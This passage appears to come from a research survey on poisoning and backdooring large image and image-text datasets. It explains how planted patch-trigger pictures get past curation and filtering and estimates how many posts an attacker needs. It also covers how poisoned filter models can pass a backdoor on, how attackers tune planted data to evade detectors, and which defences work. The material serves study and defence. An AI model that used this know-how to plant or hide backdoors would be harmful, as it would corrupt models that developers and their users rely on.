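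Pictures without captions need a different kind of selection. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) started with existing datasets whose content they considered useful, including ImageNet and a collection of landmarks. They used an encoder to compute embeddings for these seed pictures and for 1.2 billion web pictures, from which they had removed near-copies. For each picture in the larger seed datasets, they typically selected the four web pictures with the closest embeddings. For the smaller ones, they grouped the web pictures by similarity and sampled from the groups that matched the seeds. The resulting dataset contained 142 million pictures and took less than two days to assemble on 160 processors.

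This method should exclude most pictures that don't resemble anything in the seed sets. A planted picture also has to be closer to a seed than almost every other picture on the web, so someone who posts a few hundred dog photographs can't count on many of them being selected.

The seed datasets are mostly public, however, so an attacker can find out which pictures the method tends to select. The method also checks only whether a picture resembles the seeds, not whether it contains anything extra. A good photograph of a Rottweiler may have nearly the same embedding with a small square added as without it. Oquab and colleagues did not test the method on planted pictures.

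### Sampling evenly from groups

Retrieval can miss anything the seed datasets lack. Vo and colleagues designed a method to balance a collection without seeds, captions or labels. It uses k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups, or clusters, so that each point is close to the centre of its own.

K-means tends to split common things into many clusters and lump rare ones together, because this brings more points close to a centre. When Vo and colleagues made 10,000 clusters of web pictures, about 300 of the clusters showed websites. Taking the same number of pictures from each cluster would balance the data if every kind of thing had one cluster, but with k-means it tends to leave common things overrepresented.

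Vo and colleagues spread clusters more evenly across the data by clustering the cluster centres. Where pictures have density $p$ in a space of $d$ dimensions, k-means places centres with density proportional to $p^{d/(d+2)}$. In two dimensions the exponent is one half, so a region with 100 times as many pictures gets only 10 times as many centres. Clustering those centres again reduces the ratio to about 3. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, so each round evens out the differences less. They therefore repeat the clustering on selected points, and their four-level version runs k-means 31 times.

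The software then draws pictures from the top level down, splitting the total as evenly as it can among the clusters at each level. If a cluster contains fewer pictures than its quota, the software takes all of them. With clusters of sizes $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ and a target of $N$ pictures, it looks for the quota $n$ at which

$$\sum_j \min(n, s_j) \approx N$$

Suppose a collection of 20,000 pictures has three clusters: 18,000 pictures of websites, 1,800 of dogs and 200 of an unusual tool. A developer wants to keep 2,000. The quota is 900 per cluster, so the software keeps 900 websites, 900 dogs and all 200 tools. If an attacker planted all the tool pictures, their share rises from 1% to 10%, because the software keeps all of them while shrinking the collection tenfold. If the 200 planted pictures were instead among the websites, the software would keep about 10, and their share would fall from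 1% to 0.5%.

This example is only an illustration. Real collections have millions of clusters, and planted pictures will rarely fill one on their own. But the method does keep small clusters whole. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) describes it as "effectively upsampling rare concepts". In *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology* (Chen, 2025), researchers applied it to microscope images of tissue, and the smallest top-level clusters ran out of images before reaching their quota.

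The same rule makes the method useful. It favours real and planted pictures of a rare bird alike, and the software has no information that would separate them. Whether a picture with a patch stays in depends largely on where the encoder places it. If the encoder responds mostly to the dog in the picture, the picture joins a large cluster of dogs and will probably drop out. If the patch dominates the embedding, the planted pictures may form a small cluster of their own and all stay in.

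### How Meta selected pictures for DINOv3

DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, combines most of these methods. Meta started with 17 billion Instagram pictures, from which the platform's moderation had already removed some harmful content, but a picture of a dog with a coloured square on it doesn't break Instagram's rules.

Siméoni and colleagues built three sets of training data. For the first, they used Vo and colleagues' method with five levels of clusters, from 200 million at the bottom to 25,000 at the top, and sampled 1.689 billion pictures. For the second, they searched the 17 billion pictures for ones similar to those in selected seed datasets. The third consisted of existing public datasets, including two versions of ImageNet and a collection of street photographs.

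To see what this achieved, they trained a model on each kind of data for 200,000 steps, a fifth of the main training run. They tested the models on ImageNet with a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour method, which labels each picture according to the labelled pictures with the closest embeddings. They also tested the models on difficult photographs of objects (ObjectNet), photographs of plant and animal species (iNaturalist), and a search for pictures of the same Paris landmark.

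| Training data | ImageNet, linear probe | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | ObjectNet | iNaturalist | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pictures | 84.8 | 80.1 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering only | 85.4 | 79.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval only | 86.7 | 84.0 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Final mix | 87.2 | 84.6 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

The final mix did best on every test. Compared with raw pictures, it gained 16.9 points on iNaturalist and 22.6 on the Paris landmarks, but only 2.4 on the ImageNet linear probe. Some of the ImageNet gain probably comes from including ImageNet in the training data. Clustering alone did slightly worse than raw pictures on the nearest-neighbour test, and worse than retrieval on three of the five tests.

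These are good reasons to curate, but they have little to do with poisoning. None of the tests involved planted images, and a successful backdoor would hardly have changed the scores.

We can only roughly estimate how many planted pictures would get through. If all 17 billion pictures went into the clustering, the bottom level had an average of 85 pictures per cluster, and the final selection had room for about eight from each. Instagram has many pictures of dogs, so patched Rottweilers would probably be in larger-than-average clusters, and fewer than one in ten might be selected. To get 650 pictures in, an attacker would then need more than the 6,500 posts required at the average rate of about one in ten. An attacker with a rarer target could need far fewer. The retrieval step searches the same 17 billion pictures, so it could still select a picture that the clustering leaves out.

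### What if the filter itself learned from poisoned data?

Most of these methods rely on a pretrained model, often one trained on web images. The table shows each model's training data.

| Dataset or method | Model that selects the pictures | What that model learned from |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B and the DataComp baseline | OpenAI's CLIP | 400 million web pairs |
| MetaCLIP | None | Not applicable |
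| DINOv2 | An encoder trained without labels | ImageNet, the full version |
| Vo and colleagues | An encoder trained without labels | ImageNet, the 1,000-category version |
| DINOv3 | DINOv2 | 142 million pictures, mostly from the web |

An encoder trained on ImageNet selected the web images for DINOv2, and the software then grouped the images for DINOv3 by their DINOv2 embeddings. If someone had planted a backdoor in DINOv2, it could have influenced which images were selected for DINOv3.

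A developer might not notice that a filter has a backdoor. In *CleanCLIP* (2023), researchers trained OpenAI's finished CLIP model further on 500,000 image-text pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%, but it classified 94.6% of pictures with the trigger as "banana".

If a developer used this model as a similarity filter, it would probably give a high score to any picture that had the trigger and a caption about bananas. In Li and colleagues' test of a patch backdoor, a clean filter caught almost all such pairs. The poisoned filter would let them through, so an attacker could use the same patch to poison the next model. In clustering, a poisoned encoder might group pictures of many different things because they share the patch, which would change how many of them stay in the dataset.

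This risk is plausible, but no published experiment seems to have tested it from start to finish. The attacker would have to poison a model that others later choose as a filter, then plant more pictures with the same trigger and target. That could take years if they poisoned the first model by posting pictures on the web. They could act faster by offering an altered copy of a well-known model for download, but developers can guard against this by getting the model from its original publisher.

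Another precaution is to filter the data with a model trained on checked examples. *HyperCLIP* (2024) used data selected by a data filtering network, a CLIP-style model used only to choose training data. The network was first trained on 357 million image-caption pairs that people had verified. These checkers were probably not looking for small patches, but an outsider would have found it much harder to get false captions past them.

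Training a filter on checked data can also make it work better. Vo and colleagues ran their method with three encoders of the same design. The model trained on the selected pictures scored 66.4% on a set of especially difficult pictures when the encoder had learned from ImageNet, but only 39.6% when it had learned from the raw web pictures. That was worse than the 46.9% scored with no selection. So developers have a reason to avoid filters trained on raw web data even if they don't expect an attack.

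Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, compare the pipelines behind LAION, DataComp and DINOv2. They conclude that all three leave several ways to poison the data, because the pipelines depend on large amounts of material from unvetted sources. They propose a separate detector for poisoned images.

### How much planted material survives?

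The best measurement of an entire pipeline concerns text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a language model's training data. To do this without posting anything, they took pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot, replaced existing comments with their own text, and ran the altered pages through the software that developers use to prepare training data.

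Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts text from a page's code kept 71.9% of the planted ones. The pages then had to pass three kinds of filter. Simple rules about things like length and repetition let through 28.8%, a check that the text was in English let through 40.4% of the rest, and a quality score let through 47.1% of what remained. Together, the filters kept 5.5%. Removing duplicates made no difference. The overall probability is therefore

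$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13% of all pages. At this rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the data, the number that was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with software that posts comments automatically.

The filters removed most of the planted text, but they also removed most of everything else. They kept 5.5% of pages with planted comments and 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so they would reduce the planted share by only about a quarter relative to other pages with comments. Nearly all the protection comes from the drop in the number of planted documents.

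Whether planted content reaches the training data also depends on how the attacker inserts it. Graf and colleagues found that adverts loaded automatically from outside companies would not get into the training text, because the software does not include their content in the text it extracts. This would be true even if an attacker paid for thousands of adverts.

No one appears to have made an equivalent measurement for images. Li and colleagues' results come closest, but they cover a single filter and start with pairs that are already in the dataset. The figures for text don't carry over, because text pipelines filter for grammar and writing quality, while image pipelines compare captions with pictures and sample evenly from clusters. A comparable study could take a web snapshot, insert harmless marked pictures into copies of its pages, and count how many remain after each step. It would need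 to include both common and rare subjects, because balancing treats them differently.

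## Can planted images be found, or their effect removed, after collection?

If planted pictures get past the usual filters, developers can still search the data before training, train in a way that weakens the pictures' effect, repair the finished model, or clean each picture the model is later given. Most of these defences did well in their creators' own tests. But none of the search methods below has scanned a dataset larger than about 3 million examples, and one detector did far worse when other researchers tested it.

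### Searching for a patch

*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) presents PatchSearch, a method that uses the backdoor itself to find the planted pictures. PatchSearch trains an encoder on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor, and then sorts the pictures into 1,000 clusters by embedding. For a few pictures from each cluster, it finds the small square that contributes most to the picture's cluster assignment. It pastes this square on 1,000 other pictures and counts how many of them move to the same cluster. If the attack targets Rottweilers, a square showing a Rottweiler's ear should move few pictures, while the attacker's coloured square moves many because the encoder has learned to treat it as part of a Rottweiler.

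Doing this for every picture would take too long, so PatchSearch scores two pictures per cluster, drops the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats until no clusters are left. This covers about 6% of the pictures. The 20 highest-scoring squares then serve as examples for a second classifier, which checks the whole dataset. The developer deletes the pictures this classifier flags and trains a new encoder on the rest.

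Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch, which needs no trusted pictures, against Saha and colleagues' attack on ImageNet-100. About 650 of the 127,000 pictures were planted, and the model was trained with BYOL. PatchSearch flagged about 1,115 pictures, including 98% of the planted ones. The attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 0.7%, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 66%.

PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the picture, so it is unlikely to find faint triggers spread over the whole image. It also needs the encoder used for the search to have learned the backdoor well. With MoCo v2 and a small network, the attack succeeded only 14% of the time, which was too weak for PatchSearch to detect, so the researchers had to search with a larger network that was easier to attack. On data with no planted pictures, PatchSearch deleted about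 6,000 clean ones, or 5%, with only a small loss of accuracy.

Gupta and Passerone propose a detector that learns from known examples instead. They used an existing model, ImageBind, to compute embeddings for 500 ordinary pictures and 500 adversarial copies, which had small calculated changes that make an existing classifier misclassify them. They then trained simple classifiers on the embeddings to tell the two groups apart. The best classifier made no errors on the pictures held back from training.

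The researchers tested the detector on three known kinds of adversarial image, two of them with only 100 pictures each. It did less well on the kind designed to change a picture as little as possible. None of the test pictures had a backdoor trigger, and the researchers did not train a model on filtered data to see whether an attack would fail. The detector can recognise some known alterations, but these tests provide very little evidence about whether it can find planted photographs with a patch or a false caption.

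### Searching captioned data

With captioned data, a planted pair can stand out by its position among the other embeddings. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that planted pictures have unusually sparse surroundings, with few other embeddings close by. They measured this with standard methods for finding outliers. One of these gives picture $q$ the score

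$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $N_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours and $d_k$ is the distance from a picture to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. An ordinary picture is about as crowded as its neighbours and scores close to 1. If a planted picture's $k$-th neighbour is at a distance of 0.6, while its neighbours have theirs at 0.3, it scores 2.

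Huang and colleagues report that such detectors easily find planted pairs, even at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, and can scan the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions in 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 chips. They also found an unintentional backdoor in the original dataset, which a popular model released by OpenCLIP, an open-source project, had learned. Web data can evidently contain patterns that accidentally work like triggers, and someone who noticed one could exploit it without planting anything.

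Their detector did badly in a later comparison by Li and colleagues, removing on average only 7.4% of planted examples across data from 19 attacks. On a simple patch backdoor, it removed 4.8% of the planted pairs and 5.0% of the clean ones, which is no better than deleting pairs at random. The number of planted pairs may be part of the reason. Pictures with the same trigger tend to have similar embeddings, so if there are enough of them, they become each other's neighbours and no longer look isolated.

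Li and colleagues' own method, TraceGuard, looks for groups of examples that could push a model towards the same error. If an attacker gives several hundred unrelated pictures captions about a china teapot, for example, the captions will be close neighbours even though the pictures aren't. TraceGuard uses a public CLIP model to compare the neighbourhoods of pictures and captions in several ways. It also counts repeated phrases and checks whether removing one phrase from a caption would make it more like the captions of similar pictures. It then ranks the examples by different combinations of these measures and looks for ones near the top of several rankings. The number it removes depends on the data, because the developer doesn't know how many examples an attacker planted.

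Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of planted examples and 5.4% of clean ones. Models trained on the remaining data had an attack success rate, or equivalent measure, of at most 1% for 13 of the attacks. With BadCLIP++, deleting the same number of pairs at random left the success rate above 87%, compared with 4% for TraceGuard, so having less data does not alone explain the drop.

But small changes to the conditions can make TraceGuard fail. In the main comparison, it found every BadCLIP++ pair at a poisoning rate of about 0.3%. When the researchers resampled the data to vary the rate, it found none at the four rates they tried below 5%, even though it deleted 10% of the data each time. Switching to another version of CLIP also cut the share of pairs it found from 100% to 1%.

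### What false alarms cost

Suppose an attacker has planted 1,000 pictures in a dataset of 400 million, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It flags about 401,000 pictures, of which 400,000 are clean. If $r$ is the poisoning rate, $t$ the share of planted pictures that the detector flags and $f$ the share of clean pictures it flags, then

$$\text{planted share of flagged pictures} = \frac{r\,t}{r\,t + (1-r)\,f}$$

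In this example $r$ is 0.00025%, so only about one in 400 flagged pictures is planted. For half of the flagged pictures to be planted, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1,000 clean pictures in the dataset.

Published figures can therefore look much better than they would on a web dataset. In the BYOL test, where one picture in 200 was planted, 59% of the pictures PatchSearch flagged were planted, and it wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the clean ones. At the same error rates, it would flag about 1.5 million clean pictures in the larger dataset, and fewer than one flagged picture in 1,000 would be planted. TraceGuard, at its average rate of 5.4%, would delete about 21.6 million clean pairs.

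Whether this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged pictures. Deleting 400,000 of 400 million does very little harm, since developers already discard nine-tenths of what they collect for other reasons. Even a loss of 5% may be acceptable if the pictures are free and the deleted ones resemble the rest. The same loss would do more harm to a small, expensive collection, such as one of medical scans.

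At the lower error rate, people could also check the flagged pictures by hand. At one second each, 401,000 pictures would take about 111 hours, or roughly three weeks of full-time work. A second detector could shorten the list. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean pictures, and its errors were independent of the first's, only about 400 clean pictures would remain. However, the two detectors would probably make many of the same mistakes, because both tend to flag unusual pictures.

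However, a flag is poor evidence against the person who posted the picture, and a platform that blocked people because of flags would mostly punish innocent ones. Li and colleagues warn that a picture's removal does not prove malicious intent.

A detector can also delete clean data very unevenly. When Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on clean data, it deleted 5% to 10% of each single-source collection and 20% of a mixture of sources. Within the mixture, it deleted 41% of the pairs from Conceptual Captions but only 6% to 7% of those from COCO, a smaller dataset with captions written by annotators. A developer should look at which pictures a detector deletes as well as how many, especially if some subjects or places are already rare in the data.

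### Training that limits the damage

Other defences leave the planted pictures in the data but make them less effective. RoCLIP weakens the link between a picture and its own caption. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, explain that it matches pictures to the most similar captions in a random pool. A picture of a dog with a caption about a teapot might then be paired during training with another picture's caption about a dog.

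Using captions from other pictures can reduce performance on the normal task, because those captions are often less accurate. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, on COCO, RoCLIP lowered the attack measure by 20.8 percentage points but also lowered normal performance by 59.0 points. TraceGuard lowered the attack measure by 19.8 points and normal performance by only 0.5. RoCLIP might do better on a larger dataset, where the pool would be more likely to contain a suitable caption.

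SafeCLIP instead holds back doubtful pairs. It first trains on pictures and text separately, so false captions can't yet mislead the image encoder, then divides the pairs into a safe group and a risky one. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeCLIP as training pictures to match their captions only within the safe group, which grows during training. This should keep out a picture of a dog captioned as a teapot, at least at first. But, as with ordinary similarity filters, a planted pair can still get through if its picture and caption fit well.

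For training without captions, Tejankar and colleagues tested i-CutMix, which pastes a random piece of one training picture onto another. They suggest that this makes the encoder use the whole picture instead of relying on one small region. With BYOL, the attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 7.4%, and with a larger network trained by MoCo v3 it fell from 34.5% to 4.9%. Accuracy on clean pictures rose in both cases, by 5 points with MoCo v3. Pasting a black square or random noise instead of a piece of a real picture gave almost no protection.

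i-CutMix doesn't show which pictures are planted, but it costs little and needs no trusted data. It also works well together with PatchSearch. With both, the attack success rate was 0.4% to 0.5%, about the same as for a clean encoder.

### Repairing a trained model

A company that downloads a finished encoder can't search the encoder's training data, and a developer may discover a problem only after training. Saha and colleagues proposed distillation, which trains a second encoder on a smaller set of clean pictures to reproduce which pictures the first treats as similar. The trigger never appears in the clean pictures, so the second encoder has no chance to learn how the first responds to it.

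They tested this on ImageNet-100 with a poisoning rate of 1%. When a quarter of the data was clean and available for copying, the average number of false positives fell from 1,683 to 38, compared with 23 for an encoder that had never seen planted pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With only 5% of the data, false positives still fell to 54, but accuracy dropped to 32.1%. Removing the backdoor therefore takes far fewer clean pictures than keeping the encoder useful. In the same setting, PatchSearch used no trusted data and left 50 false positives, with an accuracy of 49.4%.

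In a dataset of one billion pictures, a quarter would be 250 million trusted pictures, which is hardly realistic. In the experiment, a quarter was only about 32,000. Distillation might need a fixed number of clean pictures rather than a fixed share of the dataset, but we cannot tell from these results because the experiment used only one dataset size.

Companies that use an encoder often have some clean labelled pictures of their own. Training the whole model further on these, instead of fitting a linear probe, also weakens a backdoor. In Tejankar and colleagues' test, this cut false positives from 1,709 to 686, but the attack still succeeded 14% of the time. The company would also need a separate copy of the model for each task.

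CleanCLIP trains an image-text model further on clean pairs of pictures and captions, using strongly altered versions of the pictures to weaken the link between trigger and target. Wang and colleagues compared it with their own method, GARD. For each clean picture, GARD searches for a faint change to the whole image, and separately for a patch, that moves the picture's embedding as far as possible. It then trains the encoder to give the changed versions the same embedding as the original. This can work without knowing the trigger, because a model with a backdoor is unusually sensitive to changes that resemble the trigger.

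CleanCLIP and GARD were both tested against six attacks on two versions of OpenAI's CLIP. Most of the attacks succeeded over 98% of the time before repair. With 500,000 clean image-text pairs and the ViT-B/32 version, CleanCLIP cut the success rate of two attacks to about 0.1% or less, but a plain patch still succeeded 31% of the time and a trigger called BadCLIP 77%. Accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points. GARD used 20,000 clean ImageNet pictures and cut the success rate of all six attacks to below 1% on both versions. Accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points on ViT-B/32 but by up to 6.2 on the other version.

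GARD needs both kinds of change. BadCLIP still succeeded 99.8% of the time without the patches, and BadVision, an attack with a trigger spread over the picture, succeeded 37% of the time when GARD left out the changes to the whole image. GARD also needs enough clean pictures, because BadVision still succeeded 87.6% of the time when GARD used 1,000. The 20,000 pictures included 20 from each of the 1,000 categories in the accuracy test, so a company that uses the model for very different pictures may lose more accuracy.

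### Cleaning pictures at the time of use

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy designed CLIPGuard for companies that use an encoder through an online service and can't change it. CLIPGuard covers each part of an incoming image in turn and measures how much the embedding changes. Covering a trigger usually changes the embedding much more than you'd expect from the trigger's size. The software then outlines the suspicious region more precisely, replaces it with a plausible background and sends the cleaned image to the encoder.

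CLIPGuard needs no clean data and reduced attack success to as little as 1.05%. It was tested on only two datasets with ten categories each, with the trigger on 10% of the training pictures. CLIPGuard also runs the encoder many times for each picture, which may be acceptable for occasional uploads but hardly for continuous video.

The table brings together the defences for which there are figures. CleanCLIP and GARD's results are for ViT-B/32.

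| Defence | When it acts | Data in the test | Effect on planted examples or attack success | Cost | Trusted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch | Before training | 127,000 pictures | 42.0% to 0.7% | Almost no accuracy | None |
| Density detector, retested by Li and colleagues | Before training | 19 attacks | 7.4% of planted examples removed | 3.8% of clean examples | None |
| TraceGuard | Before training | 19 attacks, many on 100,000 pairs | 98.4% of planted examples removed | 5.4% of clean examples | None |
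| RoCLIP, tested by Li and colleagues | During training | COCO | Attack measure 20.8 points lower | 59.0 points on the normal task | None |
| i-CutMix | During training | 127,000 pictures | 42.0% to 7.4% | None | None |
| Distillation | After training | 127,000 pictures | 34.0% to 0.8% | 5.5 points of accuracy | About 32,000 pictures |
| CleanCLIP | After training | Six attacks | 99% or more to between 0.04% and 77% | 5 to 8 points | 500,000 pairs |
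| GARD | After training | Six attacks | 99% or more to below 1% | Up to 2.5 points | 20,000 pictures |
| CLIPGuard | At time of use | Two ten-category datasets | As low as 1.05% | Extra computing for every picture | None |

### What researchers can prove

Experiments can't rule out a cleverer attack, so some researchers have looked for guarantees. In January 2025, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues proved in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that, under certain assumptions, an attack that works well can also be detected.

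Their test asks which labels are plausible for a picture, given a dataset. For each possible label, it calculates what share of the examples in the dataset look at least as unusual as the picture would with that label. The label is plausible if this share exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. With clean data, the correct label is plausible at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the time. For two independent clean datasets, the chance that they have no plausible label in common is therefore limited:

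$$P(\text{no plausible label in common}) \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^2$$

With a threshold of 5%, the two datasets should have no plausible label in common for at most 9.75% of pictures. Suppose someone has poisoned one of the datasets so that dogs with a patch are classified as teapots. For a patched dog, the clean dataset makes "dog" plausible and rules out "teapot", while the poisoned one leaves only "teapot", so the two share no label. If the attack works on most patched pictures, this happens far more often than chance allows, and the test detects the poisoning.

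The proof holds however much computing power the attacker has, but it covers only some attacks. It assumes labelled data with a limited number of labels, in which the order of the examples doesn't matter. It also assumes that the attacker changes existing examples rather than adding new ones. The developer needs a comparison dataset known to be clean. Under the proof's definition, an attack is effective only if it changes the plausible labels in the way just described, so the definition already contains much of the conclusion.

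Neither unlabelled web pictures nor free-form captions meet these conditions. The proof also doesn't cover posting new pictures, although replacing pictures at addresses in an index would fit that part of it. In experiments on small pictures, the test did about as well as the best existing methods against simple patches. Against a subtler attack, it missed 9% of the poisoned items and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 12 million items in a clean dataset of 400 million.

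Li and colleagues derive a more modest result for captioned data. Let $\kappa$ be the change in the model that an attack needs, $r$ the poisoning rate and $m$ the number of patterns that planted examples share, such as a patch or a phrase. Then at least one pattern must have a combined influence $I$ on training of

$$I \ge \frac{\kappa - |R|}{r\,m}$$

where $R$ covers effects that their approximation leaves out and must be smaller than $\kappa$. If the attacker plants a tenth as many examples, this minimum becomes ten times as large. An attacker therefore can't make the planted examples both very few and individually harmless. But a developer can't observe this influence before training. TraceGuard's measurements only stand in for it, and Li and colleagues say that the derivation does not guarantee that they will separate planted examples from clean ones.

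### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these methods are public, so an attacker can test planted pictures against them before posting any. Li and colleagues tested this by changing planted pictures and captions to evade TraceGuard. When they changed both in the BadCLIP++ attack, the share of planted pairs that TraceGuard found fell from 100% to 1%. But the attack's success rate without any defence also fell, from 87% to 8%.

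An attack called Text-Guided Backdoor did not have this problem. When the researchers used two alternative wordings across the planted captions, TraceGuard found 13% of the pairs instead of all. After filtering, the attack succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 2% for the original version. Without filtering, it succeeded 34% of the time, slightly more than the original, although results varied a lot between training runs.

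GARD held up better when its developers, Wang and colleagues, tested it against two attacks designed with full knowledge of it. One of the attacks simulated the repair while planting the backdoor. Both succeeded at least 97% of the time before the repair and less than 1% afterwards. These are good results, but a defence's developers have less reason than an attacker to break it and usually stop after a few attempts, so independent tests would be more convincing.

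An attacker who plants pictures on the web also has to choose them before knowing which defence the developer will use, perhaps years later. These tests leave out that disadvantage. Once the developer has stored a copy, the attacker can't improve the pictures in it, but the developer can search the data again or repair the model whenever a better method appears. By contrast, an attacker who releases a finished model can first test it against every defence known at the time.

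### Larger datasets and the need for trusted pictures

Computing time need not prevent a developer from searching a large dataset. If the density detector's running time grew in proportion to the data, scanning 400 million pairs would take about 130 processor hours and cost a few hundred dollars. But nobody knows whether it would find anything. Planted images made up at least one in 200 pictures in the PatchSearch tests, but only one in 400,000 for each target in the LAION-400M experiment.

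PatchSearch would have a different problem, because a dataset the size of DINOv3's would need either very large clusters or very many of them. With 1,000 clusters, each would have about 1.7 million pictures. Even if all 650 planted pictures were in one cluster, a sample of two would almost never include one. Keeping the clusters as small as in the original test would take about 13 million clusters. PatchSearch would then have to make more than 100 billion test pictures with pasted squares, or about 60 for every picture in the dataset. A developer could search smaller portions separately, but each might contain too few planted pictures for the encoder to learn the backdoor.

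Repair methods scale more easily, because the computation they need depends mainly on the size of the model and the clean dataset. But they require pictures that the developer can trust. Tejankar and colleagues point out that this trusted data may have biases that carry over to the repaired model. If the trusted pictures come from the same websites as the rest, they may also include some of the attacker's.

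Even methods that need no trusted pictures can depend on a trusted model, as TraceGuard does on OpenAI's CLIP.

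## Does stricter selection bring the cost and the bias back?

A developer who worries about planted pictures could train only on pictures that pass a strict filter or come from trusted sources. This brings some of the old bias back. Common filters remove pictures linked to certain groups and regions more often than others, and models trained on the remaining pictures perform worse on content from outside rich Western countries. Other kinds of selection reduce bias, however. Stricter selection need not bring back the full labelling cost, because people can check a small part of a dataset for far less than labelling all of it would cost, but a partial check finds very few planted pictures.

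### Who gets filtered out?

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied the similarity filter that DataComp uses as a baseline. They took 12.8 million image-text pairs from CommonPool, kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores, and compared how often pairs linked to different groups passed the filter.

CommonPool doesn't record who appears in its pictures, so the researchers estimated this. They searched the captions for words such as "lesbian" and "Muslim", and ran Amazon's face analysis software on 100,000 pictures, about 11,000 of which showed exactly one face. Captions with words for LGBTQ+ identities passed filtering much less often than captions with other identity words. The software classed 42% more of the faces as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more after it.

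Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because a group that starts with fewer pictures also loses a larger share of them. Their results for race fit the pattern less well. White faces made up about two-thirds of the total but passed less often than Black or Latino faces, and Asian faces passed least often.

Language strongly affected which pairs passed. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed. Since the overall pass rate was 30%, English captions made up about 57% of the pairs that passed, and only about one in five other pairs passed. CLIP learned mainly from English text, so its scores are unreliable for captions in Tamil or Thai. Pairs from non-Western websites also tended to pass less often. This gap was smaller among English captions alone, but it did not disappear.

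These figures depend on software that guesses gender and race and makes more mistakes for some groups than others. They also don't show why a pair failed the filter. Some websites may write worse alt-text, but a developer who uses the filter loses the pictures whatever the reason.

Hong and colleagues also cite earlier warnings about such losses. In 2021 Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe used hypothetical examples to argue that a CLIP filter could accept racist or misogynist captions and reject harmless ones. Muller and Strohmayer described data cleaning as a form of erasure that is hard to detect. Someone who sees only the finished dataset cannot tell which weddings, festivals or family photographs were removed.

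### English-only and worldwide data

In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured how a language filter affects the trained model. They trained CLIP-style models on English image-caption pairs only, on pairs in all languages, and on those same multilingual pairs with the captions machine-translated into English. Each model saw 10 billion pairs, and they trained three of each kind to check that the differences were not due to chance.

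*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) later reported a similar comparison with a larger model. It extended MetaCLIP's method of balancing caption words to more than 300 languages, each with its own word list and limit.

The table shows how often the models were right without further training. Dollar Street contains household objects, GeoDE contains everyday objects from six world regions, and the landmarks come from 84 countries. The two studies used different models and scoring, so only figures from the same study can be compared.

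| Study and training data | Dollar Street | Landmarks | GeoDE | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouget and colleagues, English | 48.5% | 43.8% | 91.8% | 70.4% |
| Pouget and colleagues, worldwide | 48.8% | 46.2% | 92.0% | 66.8% |
| Pouget and colleagues, worldwide, translated | 50.0% | 49.5% | 92.8% | 68.2% |
| Chuang and colleagues, English, 13 billion pairs seen | 37.2% | 52.8% | 93.4% | 80.4% |
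| Chuang and colleagues, worldwide, 13 billion | 37.2% | 65.8% | 94.3% | 79.5% |
| Chuang and colleagues, worldwide, 29 billion | 37.9% | 69.0% | 93.4% | 81.3% |

Worldwide data helped most with landmarks. One of Pouget and colleagues' English-only models mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada. Recognition of household objects improved much less, and in MetaCLIP 2 it did not improve until the model was trained on more image-text pairs. This may be because stoves and toothbrushes appear often in English captions, while a tower in Tehran rarely does.

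On Dollar Street, the change was small on average but larger for poor households. Pouget and colleagues' English-only models recognised 29.9% of objects in the poorest homes and 62.4% in the richest, a gap of 32.5 percentage points. With translated worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points.

A developer who tested only on ImageNet would miss this and conclude that the English filter was an improvement. Training on both English and translated worldwide data can keep most of the benefits of each. When Pouget and colleagues trained on translated worldwide data for five-sixths of the time and on English data for the rest, ImageNet accuracy was 70.3%, almost the same as with English alone, and landmark accuracy was 45.9%. An equal mixture throughout training gave 69.7% on ImageNet and 48.3% on landmarks.

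Chuang and colleagues eliminated the drop in ImageNet accuracy, but they needed 2.3 times as many training pairs and a large model. A smaller model's accuracy still fell from 79.5% to 78.8%. Broad coverage therefore raises computing costs, even though nobody has to label the data.

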